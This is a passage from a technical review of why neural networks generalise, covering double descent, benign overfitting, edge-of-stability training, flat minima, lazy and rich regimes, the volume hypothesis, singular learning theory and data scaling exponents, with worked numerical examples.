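| 100 | 0.67 |

The usual curve also falls at the start, as the model gains useful inputs. There is no initial fall here because each randomly chosen input adds more estimation error than signal.

A single example whose target is pure noise, *e*, shows where the peak comes from. The smallest weights that fit it are *e***x**/|**x**|², with squared length *e*²/|**x**|². If there is only one input, it may be close to zero, and then only a very large weight can fit the noise. For a Gaussian input, the average of 1/*x*² is infinite. With *p* inputs, |**x**|² is usually near *p* and rarely near zero, and the average of 1/|**x**|² is 1/(*p* − 2) for *p* of 3 or more. For *n* examples the corresponding factor is *n*/(*p* − *n* − 1), which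 is very large just above *p* = *n* and shrinks as *p* grows. Inputs that the model leaves out act as further noise and raise the peak.

However, extra weights do not make up for missing data. Of the final error of 0.67, only 0.03 comes from fitting noise in the training data, and 0.04 is noise that no model could predict. The other 0.60 is signal the model misses because 40 examples are too few to determine 100 equally important weights.

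### When fitting noise does little harm

Overfitting is benign if a model fits every noisy target exactly and its error on new data still approaches the lowest possible. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) shows that for minimum-norm regression, this depends on the spectrum of the data, meaning how much the inputs vary in each direction.

Suppose the inputs have ten strong directions of variance 1, which carry all the signal, and 100,000 weak directions of variance 0.0001. There are 1,000 examples with noise of variance σ². The weak part of each input has a squared length of about 100,000 × 0.0001 = 10, and in so many dimensions the weak parts of any two inputs are nearly at right angles. To reproduce noise *e* in one example, the fit adds about *e*/10 times that example's weak part to the weights. This changes the prediction for that example by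 *e*/10 × 10 = *e*, as required, and hardly affects the others. On a new input, the thousand additions mostly cancel and leave an average squared error of

1,000σ² × (100,000 × 0.0001²)/10² = 0.01σ².

Estimating the ten strong weights from noisy data adds about another (10/1,000)σ² = 0.01σ² to the test error, but ordinary regression on those ten directions would add the same amount. Memorising all the noise therefore adds only about 1% of the noise variance. Nagarajan and Kolter's linear classifier, which has many noise coordinates, works in much the same way.

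Bartlett and colleagues prove that, up to constant factors, noise adds

σ²(*k*/*n* + *n*/*R*).

Here *k* is the number of strong directions and *R* is the effective number of weak ones. *R* equals the square of the sum of the weak directions' variances, divided by the sum of their squared variances. *k* is the smallest number for which, after setting aside the *k* strongest directions, the total remaining variance divided by the largest remaining variance is at least a constant times *n*. The theorem assumes that the best possible prediction is linear and that the inputs' components along the different directions are independent and rarely extreme. *A Transport Geometry of Benign Overfitting* (2026) finds that adding directions of enormous variance raises the error from noise only in proportion to their number, so the strength of a strong direction hardly matters.

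The weak directions also shrink the learned signal, so their total variance must not be too large. In the example, they act like a penalty on large weights and multiply the strong weights by 1,000/(1,000 + 10), which shrinks them by about 1%. If the total variance of the weak directions were 1,000 instead of 10, the strong weights would shrink by half.

Fitting noise does harm if there are too few weak directions to absorb it. The excess error then stays above a fixed fraction of σ², however much data there is. This happens, for instance, if the variance of the *i*-th direction falls as 1/*i*². For a fixed source with infinitely many directions, Bartlett and colleagues find only a narrow range of benign spectra, in which the variances fall just fast enough to have a finite sum. Even then, the error can fall very slowly. *Benign Overfitting Property of the Minimum ℓ_q-norm Interpolant Estimator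 in Regression Problem* (2026) gives a rate of 1/√(log *n*) for this case, so going from a thousand examples to a million improves the guarantee by a factor of only 1.4. The range of benign spectra is much wider if the number of dimensions is finite but grows faster than the number of examples, and every direction has a little variance.

The assumption of a linear target also matters. *The Implicit Bias of Benign Overfitting* (2022) shows that if the true relationship is not linear, the minimum-norm fit generally does not approach even the best linear prediction. It concludes that benign overfitting should not be expected in general, even in linear regression.

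Networks can also fit noise with or without harm. In *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026) trained fully connected networks with two, four and six hidden layers on CIFAR-10 after changing 30% of the labels. All three eventually fitted the correct and the wrong labels about equally well. In the largest, test loss began to fall again after about 7,000 passes through the data, but in the smaller two it never did, even over a million passes. The networks with four and six layers separated the internal activations of correctly and wrongly labelled images to a similar degree. So neither fitting the noise nor separating it internally was enough to bring the test loss down again. The larger networks were both deeper and wider, so the experiment doesn't separate the effects of depth and width.

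### Large margins in classification

In classification, the loss often has no minimum at any finite weights. If a linear rule separates two classes, scaling up its weights makes every prediction more confident and lowers the logistic loss. Gradient descent therefore makes the weights grow without limit, but Lafon and Thomas present the theorem that their direction converges to that of the maximum-margin separator, the rule whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training examples. The theorem covers linear classifiers trained on separable data with a small fixed step size and a loss that has an exponential tail, such as the logistic loss.

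Each example contributes to the gradient roughly in proportion to e^(−*s*), where *s* is the score of its correct class. An example with a score of 10 therefore contributes about 22,000 times as much as one with a score of 20. As the weights grow, only the examples nearest the boundary still affect the gradient's direction, and the starting point's contribution to the weights becomes negligible.

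Simon and colleagues cite an analogous result by Lyu and Li (2020) for homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a power of that constant. But even in the linear case, the theorem also applies to random labels if a linear rule can separate them. A preference for large margins helps explain good predictions only if the true classes are well separated.

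### Low rank in deep linear networks

A deep linear network multiplies its input by several weight matrices in turn, with no non-linear step between them. It can compute only linear functions, but training it differs from training a single matrix. The map from inputs to outputs is a sum of components, each defined by a pair of singular vectors and a singular value that gives its strength. The network learns the stronger components first.

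For two layers, write *s* for the learned strength of one component and *c* for its true strength. If both layers start with equal, small weights on this component, the strength grows as

d*s*/d*t* = 2*s*(*c* − *s*),

whereas for a single layer the rate is just *c* − *s*. The extra factor *s* appears because the gradient for each layer is proportional to the other layer's weight. Growth is therefore slow at first and then accelerates, and strong components take off much sooner. Suppose two components have true strengths of 4 and 1, and both start at 0.0001. At time 2, the two-layer network has learned 99.6% of the strong component and about 0.5% of the weak one. A single layer starting near zero would have learned about 86% of each.

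Partway through training, then, the network computes a map of low rank, meaning one with few components. Simon and colleagues explain that the exact solutions assume uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, infinitely small steps, and starting weights aligned with the components of the task. Smaller starting weights, more layers and noisier gradients all strengthen the bias towards low rank. Researchers have suggested that this bias improves generalisation by separating signal from noise, which works if the signal lies in the strong components. If training continues long enough, the network will also learn weak components produced by noise.

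### How the step size limits curvature

The results so far assume small steps, but engineers usually train networks with large ones. In the two-weight example, each step multiplies the error by 1 − 5η, where η is the step size and 5 is the curvature of the loss in the direction of movement. If η is above 0.4, the error grows at every step. In general, gradient descent is stable near a minimum only if the largest curvature there, called the sharpness, is at most 2/η. The sharpness is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss.

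In linear regression the data fix the curvature, but in a network it changes with the weights. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) reports that sharpness typically rises during training until it reaches 2/η, then hovers there. The loss goes up and down from step to step but keeps falling over longer periods. Reducing the step size η partway through training made sharpness rise again until it reached the new limit. These experiments used the whole training set for each step. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, proved that the same behaviour occurs for a simple function they constructed, where training ends with the sharpness just below 2/η.

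The step size therefore limits sharpness. Wu, Wang and Fazel (2025), in *Theoretical Insights on Training Instability in Deep Learning*, show how this can simplify the learned function. They fitted 30 noisy points on a line with a network of 1,000 ReLU units, which are hinges like those in the memorisation proof. As they raised the step size from 0.01 to 0.5, the network learned curves with fewer straight pieces.

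A theorem by Qiao and colleagues (2024), which Wu and colleagues present, explains the result for one-dimensional inputs and squared loss. Stability limits the total bending of the learned function,

∫ |*f*″(*x*)| *g*(*x*) d*x*,

to an amount that grows roughly as 1/η. The weighting *g* depends on the data and is close to zero at the edges of their range, so the function can still bend sharply there. A curve through many noisy points must bend a great deal, so gradient descent can settle on one only if its steps are tiny. This is the opposite of benign overfitting, since large steps protect the network by preventing it from fitting the noise.

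The choice of loss affects this argument. Wu and colleagues report that a sharpness cap of 2/η does not guarantee generalisation with the logistic loss. In logistic regression, for example, the curvature never exceeds the loss, so any rule that separates the training data becomes flat once its weights are large enough.

### When the shape of the data defeats the cap

*Generalization Below the Edge of Stability* (Liang, Cloninger and colleagues, ICLR 2026) extends this analysis to inputs with many dimensions. It covers networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, trained with squared loss, at every setting of the weights whose sharpness is at most 2/η. Whether these networks generalise depends on how easily flat boundaries can cut the training inputs into small groups.

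Each ReLU unit is active on one side of a flat boundary and outputs zero on the other. A unit that is active on much of the data adds a lot to the curvature, so the cap restricts it strongly. A unit that is active on a single training example adds very little. If the inputs lie on a sphere, a flat boundary can slice off a small cap containing just one of them, and the network can memorise each example with its own unit. Liang and colleagues prove that for *n* different inputs on a sphere of radius 1, some network with at most *n* hidden units fits any labels between −*D* and *D* with a sharpness of at most

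1 + (*D*² + 2)/*n*.

For 1,000 examples with labels between −1 and 1, this is 1.003. The cap would exclude such a network only if the step size were close to 2 or larger.

When the inputs fill several *m*-dimensional balls inside a much larger space, they leave less room for such cuts, and the generalisation gap of every network under the cap shrinks at least as fast as about *n*^(−1/(2*m*+4)). The exponent depends only on *m*, although the constants may also depend on the dimension of the surrounding space. For inputs on a few lines (*m* = 1), halving the bound takes 64 times as much data, though Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are not tight.

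Their experiments show a much clearer contrast. They trained networks on noisy targets with 50-dimensional inputs that were either spread over a sphere or lying on 20 lines. The noise had variance 1, and they measured the error against the noise-free targets of the training examples. The error was 1.02 on the sphere, about the same as for a network that had memorised the noise, but 0.07 on the lines. Most units in the sphere network were active on less than 10% of the data, while many in the line network were active on 10% to 40%. In another test with 30,000 examples, a network quickly fitted noisy targets when the inputs were Gaussian, but resisted fitting them for tens of thousands of steps when the inputs were MNIST digits.

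This helps explain why the same method can memorise one data set and find a pattern in another. However, the theorems cover only one hidden layer and squared loss. In a deeper network, each layer changes the geometry of the data passed to the next, and Liang and colleagues leave that case open.

### Whether flat minima generalise better

PAC-Bayes bounds favour flat minima, where small changes to the weights hardly increase the loss, and many researchers have held that such minima generalise better. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) objected in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* that flatness depends on how the function is parameterised.

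Consider a network with one ReLU unit, *f*(*x*) = *b* · max(*ax*, 0), and one training example with input 1 and target 1. For positive weights with *ab* = 1, the fit is exact. With the loss ½(*ab* − 1)², the sharpness at such a point is *a*² + *b*²:

| Weights (*a*, *b*) | Learned function for *x* > 0 | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | *x* | 2 |
| (10, 0.1) | *x* | about 100 |
| (100, 0.01) | *x* | about 10,000 |

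Dinh and colleagues prove that multiplying one layer's weights in a ReLU network by a positive constant and dividing the next layer's by it can make almost any minimum as sharp as one likes without changing the network's predictions. Flatness can also be measured by the volume of the region around a minimum where the loss is nearly the same, but this volume is infinite for every minimum with non-zero weights, so the measure rates them all as equally flat.

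The objection shows that a sharp minimum can generalise well, but it doesn't settle whether a flat one always does. The edge-of-stability results still hold, because they concern the weights that training can reach. With a step size of 0.1, the cap on sharpness is 20, so gradient descent can settle at (1, 1) but not at (10, 0.1). It can still learn the function, because (1, 1) gives the same function and is flat enough. But some flat minima generalise badly, as in the networks that memorise points on a sphere.

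In some settings flatness does identify the right answer. Wu and colleagues describe the problem of recovering a large, low-rank matrix from a limited number of random measurements. A two-layer linear network can fit the measurements exactly in many ways, but the flattest fits recover the matrix exactly with high probability if the number of measurements is at least a constant times the matrix's rank times its width. "Flattest" here means having the smallest total curvature over all directions, which is a different measure from sharpness. The theorem does not show that gradient descent finds these fits.

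Experiments on ordinary networks suggest that flatter minima generalise better. *Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-tailed Noise* (2021) cites a comparison by Jiang and colleagues (2019) of more than 40 measures, in which sharpness measures predicted generalisation best. It also notes that training methods designed to find flat minima have improved test accuracy, though flatness might not be the reason.

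Later results are less favourable. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) reports that a survey of modern architectures, *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023), found no strong correlation between the two. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) cites experiments in which flatter minima generalised worse. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, found that a tighter decision boundary can increase sharpness even when a network generalises perfectly, so some tasks may need sharper solutions. *Rényi Sharpness* proposes another measure of sharpness and reports a strong correlation for it, but a correlation that depends so much on the definition is poor evidence that flatness is a general cause of good generalisation. The theorems that connect low curvature to good predictions all specify the architecture, the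 loss and the data.

### Lazy and rich training

Training can reduce the error to zero without changing a network's internal features much. To see how, approximate the network near its starting weights **θ**₀ by a straight-line formula:

*f*(*x*; **θ**) ≈ *f*(*x*; **θ**₀) + ∇*f*(*x*; **θ**₀) · (**θ** − **θ**₀).

The gradient ∇*f*(*x*; **θ**₀) is a fixed list of numbers for each input, and training adjusts only how much each number counts. If the approximation holds throughout training, the network is in the lazy regime and behaves like a kernel method, which predicts from similarities between a new input and the training inputs. The similarity between *x* and *x*′ is the dot product ∇*f*(*x*; **θ**₀) · ∇*f*(*x*′; **θ**₀), called the neural tangent kernel.

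With squared loss and small steps, lazy training is linear regression on these fixed numbers, so gradient descent finds the fit that needs the smallest total change in the weights. The results on double descent and noise then apply here too, with the kernel's spectrum in place of the inputs' spectrum. Simon and colleagues report that this theory can accurately predict the test error of such networks for a given task.

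In the rich regime, the internal features change to suit the task. One way to control which regime occurs is to scale the network's output. If the multiplier is large, tiny changes to the weights are enough to fit the targets, and the features barely move. Simon and colleagues showed this by repeating an experiment by Chizat and colleagues (2019). They trained a network with 200 hidden units to imitate one with three. With an output multiplier of 0.1, the 200 units grew and turned towards the directions of the three units. With a multiplier of 30, the loss also fell, but the units hardly moved.

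Infinitely wide networks can also train in either regime. Scaling the final layer's weights by 1/√width gives the lazy limit, and scaling them by 1/width gives a rich limit, in which features change. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a continuum between the two regimes, set by the size of the starting weights in different layers. The regime can also change during training. *On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD* (2026) proves that adding noise to the labels drives two-layer linear networks out of the lazy regime. *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias* (2026) cites work that interprets delayed generalisation as a move from lazy to rich training.

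Later stages of training may be lazy even if the earlier ones were rich. Simon and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning a language model (training it further on a narrower task) is close to lazy. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) hypothesises that the same is true of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. If this is right, the features inside a fine-tuned model come mostly from its original training, and studying them would reveal little about what fine-tuning added.

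A theory of the lazy regime can predict the learned function and its error, but not which representations a network learns, because it assumes that they stay as they were at the start of training. A network's good predictions do not show which regime it trained in, since lazy and rich training can both fit the same task. Comparing representations directly may not show this either, depending on the similarity measure. *Geometry-aware similarity metrics for neural representations on Riemannian and statistical manifolds* (2026) compared lazy and rich networks trained on one classification task. Their representations were nearly identical by some standard similarity measures, but a measure sensitive to each representation's internal geometry showed clear differences, mostly near the boundaries between classes.

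## How architecture favours simple functions

Networks often generalise no matter which optimiser trained them. *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* (Huang, Emam and colleagues, 2020) trained one image classifier with 13 methods, two of which do not follow gradients. All 13 versions generalised far better than a linear model, so some of the preference for functions that generalise probably comes from the architecture.

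The volume hypothesis takes this idea furthest, holding that the great majority of parameter settings that fit the training data also generalise well. If so, picking one of them at random would work about as well as gradient descent. The simplest way to pick one is guess and check, which redraws every weight at random until the network fits all the training examples. Chiang, Ni and colleagues proposed the hypothesis in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (2023) after finding that several gradient-free methods matched the test accuracy of stochastic gradient descent (SGD) on small training sets.

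### Why random weights tend to give simple functions

Many parameter settings can compute the same function, and simple functions have more such settings than complicated ones. *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (Buzaglo, Harel et al., 2024) illustrates this with computer programs written as strings of bits. Suppose all 1,000-bit strings are equally likely and the computer ignores everything after the first end marker. A 20-bit program, marker included, can be followed by any of 2^980 endings, so the chance that a random string encodes it is about one in a million. For a 100-bit program, the chance is about one in 10^30. This bias towards short programs would disappear if each program had exactly one string.

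In a neural network, the weights of unused units correspond to the ignored bits. Suppose a network has 20 inputs, 1,000 hidden units and one output, and each of its 21,000 weights has one of 16 values, including zero. Suppose also that a "teacher" network with five hidden units produced the labels. The large network computes the same function as the teacher if five of its units copy the teacher's and the other 995 have output weights of zero. This fixes 100 incoming and 1,000 outgoing weights, and the other 19,900 can take any value. A random draw of the weights therefore matches the teacher with a probability *p* of at least 16^−1,100.

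That is a minute probability, but the number of examples needed depends only on its logarithm. Guess and check would draw the teacher's function after about 1/*p* attempts on average, so in effect it chooses from a list of about 1/*p* functions that does not depend on the data. Buzaglo and colleagues prove that a randomly drawn network that fits the data has an error below ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of examples exceeds

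(log(1/*p*) + 3 log(2/δ))/ε.

For an error of 10% and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 30,600 examples. The standard bound for a finite class, which counts all 21,000 weights, requires about 582,000.

Unlike a compression bound, this bound requires only that a small teacher exists, but that is hard to check. Buzaglo and colleagues calculate that their bound would match the 30% test error that ResNet18, a standard image classifier, gets on ImageNet if a teacher with about 241,000 parameters could label the images correctly. Nobody knows whether such a teacher exists, and ordinary training might not find it. A small teacher almost never exists for random labels, so the bound correctly gives no guarantee for them.

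### A theorem for randomly drawn networks

With continuous weights, the set of weight settings that exactly copy a teacher has zero volume, just as a line has zero area. Buzaglo and colleagues dealt with this only for networks with one hidden layer. Madhow and Wang extended the argument to ReLU networks of any depth in *Deep lifts* (October 2026). They consider a network of width *W* and depth *D* with weights between −*M* and *M*, and draw one weight setting uniformly from all those that fit the *n* training outputs to within a tolerance τ.

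The theorem assumes that the inputs are independent and bounded and that the labels come from a function *f* without noise. It also assumes that a smaller network, of width *w* < *W* and depth *d* ≤ *D* with weights in the same range, matches *f* to within τ/2 on every possible input. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the share of new inputs on which the drawn network is wrong by more than τ is below

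(*C*₀*wWD* log *q* + log(1/δ))/*n*.

The constant *C*₀ grows in proportion to the numbers of inputs and outputs. For τ ≤ 1, log *q* is at most (*d* + 2) log(16*MwD*(*pX* + 2)/τ), where *p* is now the number of inputs and *X* is an upper bound on their size. Ignoring logarithms and constants, the error is therefore of order *wdWD*/*n*.

The proof compares the volume of good settings with that of bad ones. To find good settings, Madhow and Wang embed the small network in the large one, which they call a deep lift. If *w* = 10 and *W* = 1,000, each layer after the first has a million weights:

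| Weights | Number per layer | Permitted values |
|---|---|---|
| Between the ten working units | 100 | Close to the small network's weights |
| From working units to spare units | 9,900 | Close to zero |
| From spare units to any unit | 990,000 | Anything from −*M* to *M* |

Strongly negative biases keep the spare units at zero, so their outgoing weights have no effect. Only about 1% of the weights are restricted, and each restriction divides the volume by at most about *q*. The whole network has roughly *wWD* restrictions, so the lifts take up at least about *q*^(−*wWD*) of the weight space.

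A bad setting, one that is wrong on more than a share *t* of inputs, fits all *n* examples with probability at most (1 − *t*)^*n*, which is less than e^(−*tn*). On average, then, the bad settings that fit the data take up less than e^(−*tn*) of the space. Once *tn* is well above *wWD* log *q*, the lifts alone far outnumber these bad settings.

For *w* = 10, *d* = 3, *W* = 1,000 and *D* = 10, the product *wdWD* is 300,000, while the large network has roughly nine million parameters. For a network of this size, the VC penalty quoted by Nagarajan and Kolter corresponds to a VC dimension of about 100 million before constants. The 300,000 also omits constants and logarithms. With ten inputs, *M* = *X* = 1 and τ = 0.01, the full expression is about 7.2 million times *C*₀, divided by *n*. Even if *C*₀ were 1, the theorem would guarantee nothing without more than seven million examples.

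How the bound grows is more informative than its value. Doubling the width doubles the bound but roughly quadruples the number of parameters. Extra width therefore increases the bound less than a parameter count suggests. But the bound still gets worse as the network widens, so it cannot explain why wider networks often predict better.

### When some labels are wrong

Madhow and Wang also let an adversary see the inputs and change up to *m* labels by a bounded amount. The network has to fit the false labels too, although its error is still measured against *f*. The bound becomes, up to logarithms and constants,

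*W*(*wD* + *m*)*d*/*n*.

The proof adds a memoriser to the small network. For each false label, four hinges form a narrow bump that changes the output to match that label at its input and leaves the output at the other training inputs unchanged. The bumps are spread over the layers, about *m*/*D* per layer, so the large network needs enough spare width to hold them. The weight limit *M* must also be large, and the inputs must not cluster too tightly in their first coordinate. The memoriser serves only to count good settings, and the drawn network need not contain one.

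In the example above, 1,000 false labels raise the leading quantity from 300,000 to 3.3 million. If a fixed share ε of the labels is wrong, the bound is of order *W*ε at best, so for a network of width 1,000 it is useless unless fewer than about one label in a thousand is wrong. The result also requires the depth to grow with the data, and a log *n* factor eventually makes the bound rise again as *n* grows.

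### Random search compared with gradient descent

The theorems concern a random draw that nobody could carry out for a large network. Guess and check is feasible only for tiny training sets, since labels assigned by coin toss would be correct for all 32 examples in a two-class set only about once in four billion attempts.

In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, Peleg and Hein (2024) repeated the comparison by Chiang and colleagues on LeNet, a small convolutional network with about 44,000 parameters at full size. They trained 2,000 networks with SGD and 2,000 by guess and check to tell handwritten 0s from 7s, using 16 images. With Chiang and colleagues' starting weights, drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, SGD reached 83.6% test accuracy, compared with 82.8% for guess and check. With standard, smaller starting weights, SGD reached 96.3%.

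The large starting weights had hindered SGD. They make the network's outputs large, so the loss and its gradient are almost zero as soon as the network classifies every training image correctly, and training stalls. Guess and check is unaffected, because rescaling a layer of this network does not change its classifications. Peleg and Hein also started SGD from 500 networks that guess and check had found. These already fitted the training data perfectly, but further training raised their average test accuracy from 82.5% to 95%. So for such small training sets, gradient descent does more than pick a typical network that fits the data.

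Other experiments favour the volume hypothesis. *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022) estimated volumes for a small network that separates points on spirals, and found that most of the settings that fit the data had high test accuracy. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) reports that Yang and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion with larger training sets. In many of their models, the most common test performance among good fits matched or beat that of carefully tuned SGD, though in one case the effect disappeared in wide networks.

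Pakman and colleagues suspected that the amount of data explained the disagreement. They studied networks with 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each either +1 or −1, and training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images in ten classes. To count the weight settings at each accuracy level, they used a random walk that flips a few weights at a time and becomes less likely to enter levels it has already visited often. They obtained the counts from the correction needed to visit all levels equally often. Some runs took more than three weeks. The table gives test accuracies for their smallest network. "Random" is the most common test accuracy among settings that fit all the training images, and full-batch gradient descent uses the whole training set at each step.

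| Data set | Training images | Random | Full-batch gradient descent | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 56.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 69.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 75.7% |

Across all the networks, gradient training's lead generally shrank as the data grew, but it was still 5 to 14 percentage points with 600 images. Part of this narrowing is expected, because all the accuracies rise towards 100%. With 30 MNIST images, the random network made 1.7 times as many errors as full-batch gradient descent, and with 600 it made 2.2 times as many. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. These results are consistent with random fits catching up on large data sets, but they don't establish it. Networks with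 two-valued weights may also behave differently from ordinary ones.

Mingard and colleagues (2021) argued that SGD behaves much like Bayesian sampling, which draws settings in proportion to their prior probability and how well they fit the data. Peleg and Hein object that this approximation requires infinitely wide networks. According to Pakman and colleagues, Mingard and colleagues (2025) later found that the probability of drawing a function from a random network falls roughly exponentially with measures of the function's complexity. They also found that settings which make the network's behaviour more chaotic weaken this bias towards simple functions and harm generalisation. These findings support an architectural preference for simple functions, but gradient descent may still add to it.

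### Width and depth

Peleg and Hein found that widening a network improved SGD but left guess and check almost unchanged. Adding layers made guess and check worse, and either worsened SGD or left it unchanged. They expect deeper networks to do better with more data.

*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) proves results for a simpler problem, using a product of weight matrices to recover an unknown low-rank matrix from a few measurements. When the layers are very wide, the entries of a random product behave like independent Gaussian numbers. Fitting the measurements then gives no information about the unmeasured part of the matrix, so guess and check does no better there than weights drawn without looking at the data. But for two linear layers and suitable measurements, gradient descent from small starting weights provably recovers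 the matrix.

Depth has the opposite effect to width. A product of many random matrices is close to rank one, so if the unknown matrix has rank one, the probability that guess and check succeeds approaches 1 as layers are added. Experiments on 5-by-5 matrices with 15 measurements showed both effects. The two theorems make different assumptions about how the weights are scaled. The width theorem also holds for a fixed fitting tolerance, so guess and check might still work in wide networks with a much stricter tolerance.

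The failure at large width is consistent with Madhow and Wang's theorem, because their bound grows with *W* and so gives no guarantee if the width increases while the number of examples stays the same.

### Singular learning theory

Counting copies of a small network gives only a lower limit on the volume of good settings. Singular learning theory, developed by the statistician Sumio Watanabe, describes how that volume shrinks as we require a better fit. Suppose the loss is the negative log-probability of the correct output, as it is for language models, and let *L* be its lowest possible average. The volume of settings whose average loss is within ε of *L* typically shrinks like ε^λ as ε approaches zero, apart from logarithmic factors. The exponent λ is called the learning coefficient. A smaller λ means more settings come close to the best fit.

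Consider a network with two hidden units,

*f*(*x*) = *b*₁ tanh(*a*₁*x*) + *b*₂ tanh(*a*₂*x*),

where tanh is a smooth S-shaped function. If the target function needs both units, all four weights must be nearly right. The loss rises with the square of each weight's error, so each can be off by about √ε. The volume is then proportional to (√ε)⁴ = ε², which makes λ = 2, or half the number of parameters. That is the usual value in models where the data fix every parameter. But if the target is tanh(*x*), the network can set *b*₂ to zero, and *a*₂ can be anything. Only three weights must be nearly right, so λ is at most 1.5.

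A large network has many such free directions. If the weights in the earlier example with 1,000 hidden units were continuous, fixing 1,100 of them would be enough to copy the teacher, so λ would be at most 550, compared with 10,500 for half the parameter count. *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick*, an introduction to the theory on LessWrong, argues on these grounds that "overparameterised" networks are not really overparameterised. Dinh and colleagues' objection to flatness does not apply to λ, because scaling one layer up and the next one down changes the sharpness but not λ.

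The learning coefficient enters Bayesian learning through the free energy. A Bayesian learner gives each setting a weight equal to its prior density times e^(−*n* × average training loss). The free energy is the negative logarithm of the total weight. If the volume within ε of the minimum grows as ε^λ, summing e^(−*n*ε) over that volume gives a total proportional to *n*^(−λ), so for large *n* the free energy is approximately

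*n*·*L* + λ log *n*.

The same formula applies to a single region of the weight space, with that region's own *L* and λ, and the regions with the lowest free energy receive most of the posterior probability. Suppose a simple solution has λ = 20 and a more accurate one has λ = 50 and an average loss lower by 0.01. With 10,000 examples, the accurate solution's better fit lowers its free energy by 100 relative to the simple one, but its greater complexity raises it by 30 × log 10,000, or about 276, so the simple solution receives most of the probability. With 100,000 examples, the better fit lowers it by 1,000 and the complexity raises it by only about 345, so the accurate solution does. The two effects are equal at about 31,000 examples.

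Adding another example raises the free energy by about *L* + λ/*n* on average. This increase equals the learner's expected loss on that example when it predicts by averaging over the posterior, so its excess test loss is about λ/*n*. With 50,000 examples, the excess is 0.011 nats if λ = 550, but would be 0.21 nats if λ were half the parameter count.

### Estimating the learning coefficient

Nobody can calculate λ exactly for a large trained network, so researchers sample settings near the trained weights. If they weight these settings by e^(−*n*β × loss), the volume law implies that the average loss exceeds the minimum by λ/(*n*β). This gives the estimate

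λ ≈ *n*β × (average loss of the samples − loss at the trained weights).

β is often set to 1/log *n*. With 50,000 examples and an average excess loss of 0.02, the estimate is about 92. The samples usually come from stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which takes small gradient steps with added random noise. An extra term keeps the samples near the trained weights. The estimate describes only the region around those weights, and it can be wrong if the steps are too large or the sampling misses some directions.

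λ gives the rate at which the volume shrinks, but not the volume itself. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, estimate the volume directly, as the probability that random weights would land in a region where the network behaves in a given way. They call their results broadly consistent with the volume hypothesis, but say that confirming or refuting any specific version of it needs more research.

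### From Bayesian results to gradient descent

The Bayesian results describe where most of the probability lies among the settings that fit, while gradient descent follows a path from a particular starting point and stops after a limited time. Gradient descent may therefore have difficulty reaching a region with low free energy, and its path may run through one with little volume. An estimate of λ at the trained weights is still informative about the solution training found, but the formula λ/*n* predicts the test loss of a Bayesian average, not of the single trained network.

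Buzaglo and colleagues point out that, with enough data, bad fits take up an exponentially small share of the volume, so an algorithm that generalises badly must be strongly biased towards them. This makes good generalisation unsurprising, but it doesn't rule out such a bias. A bias towards rare settings can also help. In Peleg and Hein's experiments, SGD reached networks that generalised much better than the typical fit.

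Scherlis and Belrose suggest a more direct test: measure the volume of starting weights from which training leads to a given behaviour. That volume is almost exactly the probability that SGD produces the behaviour, so comparing it with the volume of the final weights would show how much the optimiser contributes.

### Whether simple functions have readable internals

These accounts measure simplicity differently. The work on random functions mostly uses the length of a function's description. Buzaglo and colleagues, like Madhow and Wang, use the size of the smallest network that explains the labels. The learning coefficient depends on the data as well as the architecture, because a weight counts as free if it affects the output only for inputs that never occur.

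None of these measures implies that a person could interpret the network. Madhow and Wang prove that deep lifts outnumber the bad fits, but the randomly drawn network may be a good fit of another kind, with no small network visible inside it. Even in a lift, someone would have to find the ten working units among the 1,000 in each layer and then figure out what those ten compute together.

A low λ shows that many changes to the weights make no difference, but it does not show which ones or identify any feature. λ also stays the same under any smooth, reversible change of coordinates on the weights. In a network with linear layers, rotating the internal values and undoing the rotation in the next layer can spread a feature from one unit across hundreds. This makes the units much harder to interpret, but does not change the learned mapping or λ.

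## How test error falls as data grows

For the Bayesian learner of singular learning theory, the excess test loss is about λ/*n*, so doubling the number of examples halves it. Language models improve much more slowly. Their loss never quite reaches its lower limit, however much text they train on, so how much data is enough depends on the target error.

### What a scaling exponent implies

Researchers usually describe the test loss after training on *D* examples (tokens, for a language model) with a power law:

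*L*(*D*) = *E* + *B*/*D*^α.

*E* is the irreducible loss, which remains because the data are partly unpredictable: many different words can follow the same sentence. *B*/*D*^α is the excess loss, and α is the scaling exponent. Small differences in α have large consequences:

| Exponent α | Data needed to halve the excess loss | Data needed to cut it to a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 10 times |
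| 0.5 | 4 times | 100 times |
| 0.25 | 16 times | 10,000 times |
| 0.14 | about 140 times | about 14 million times |

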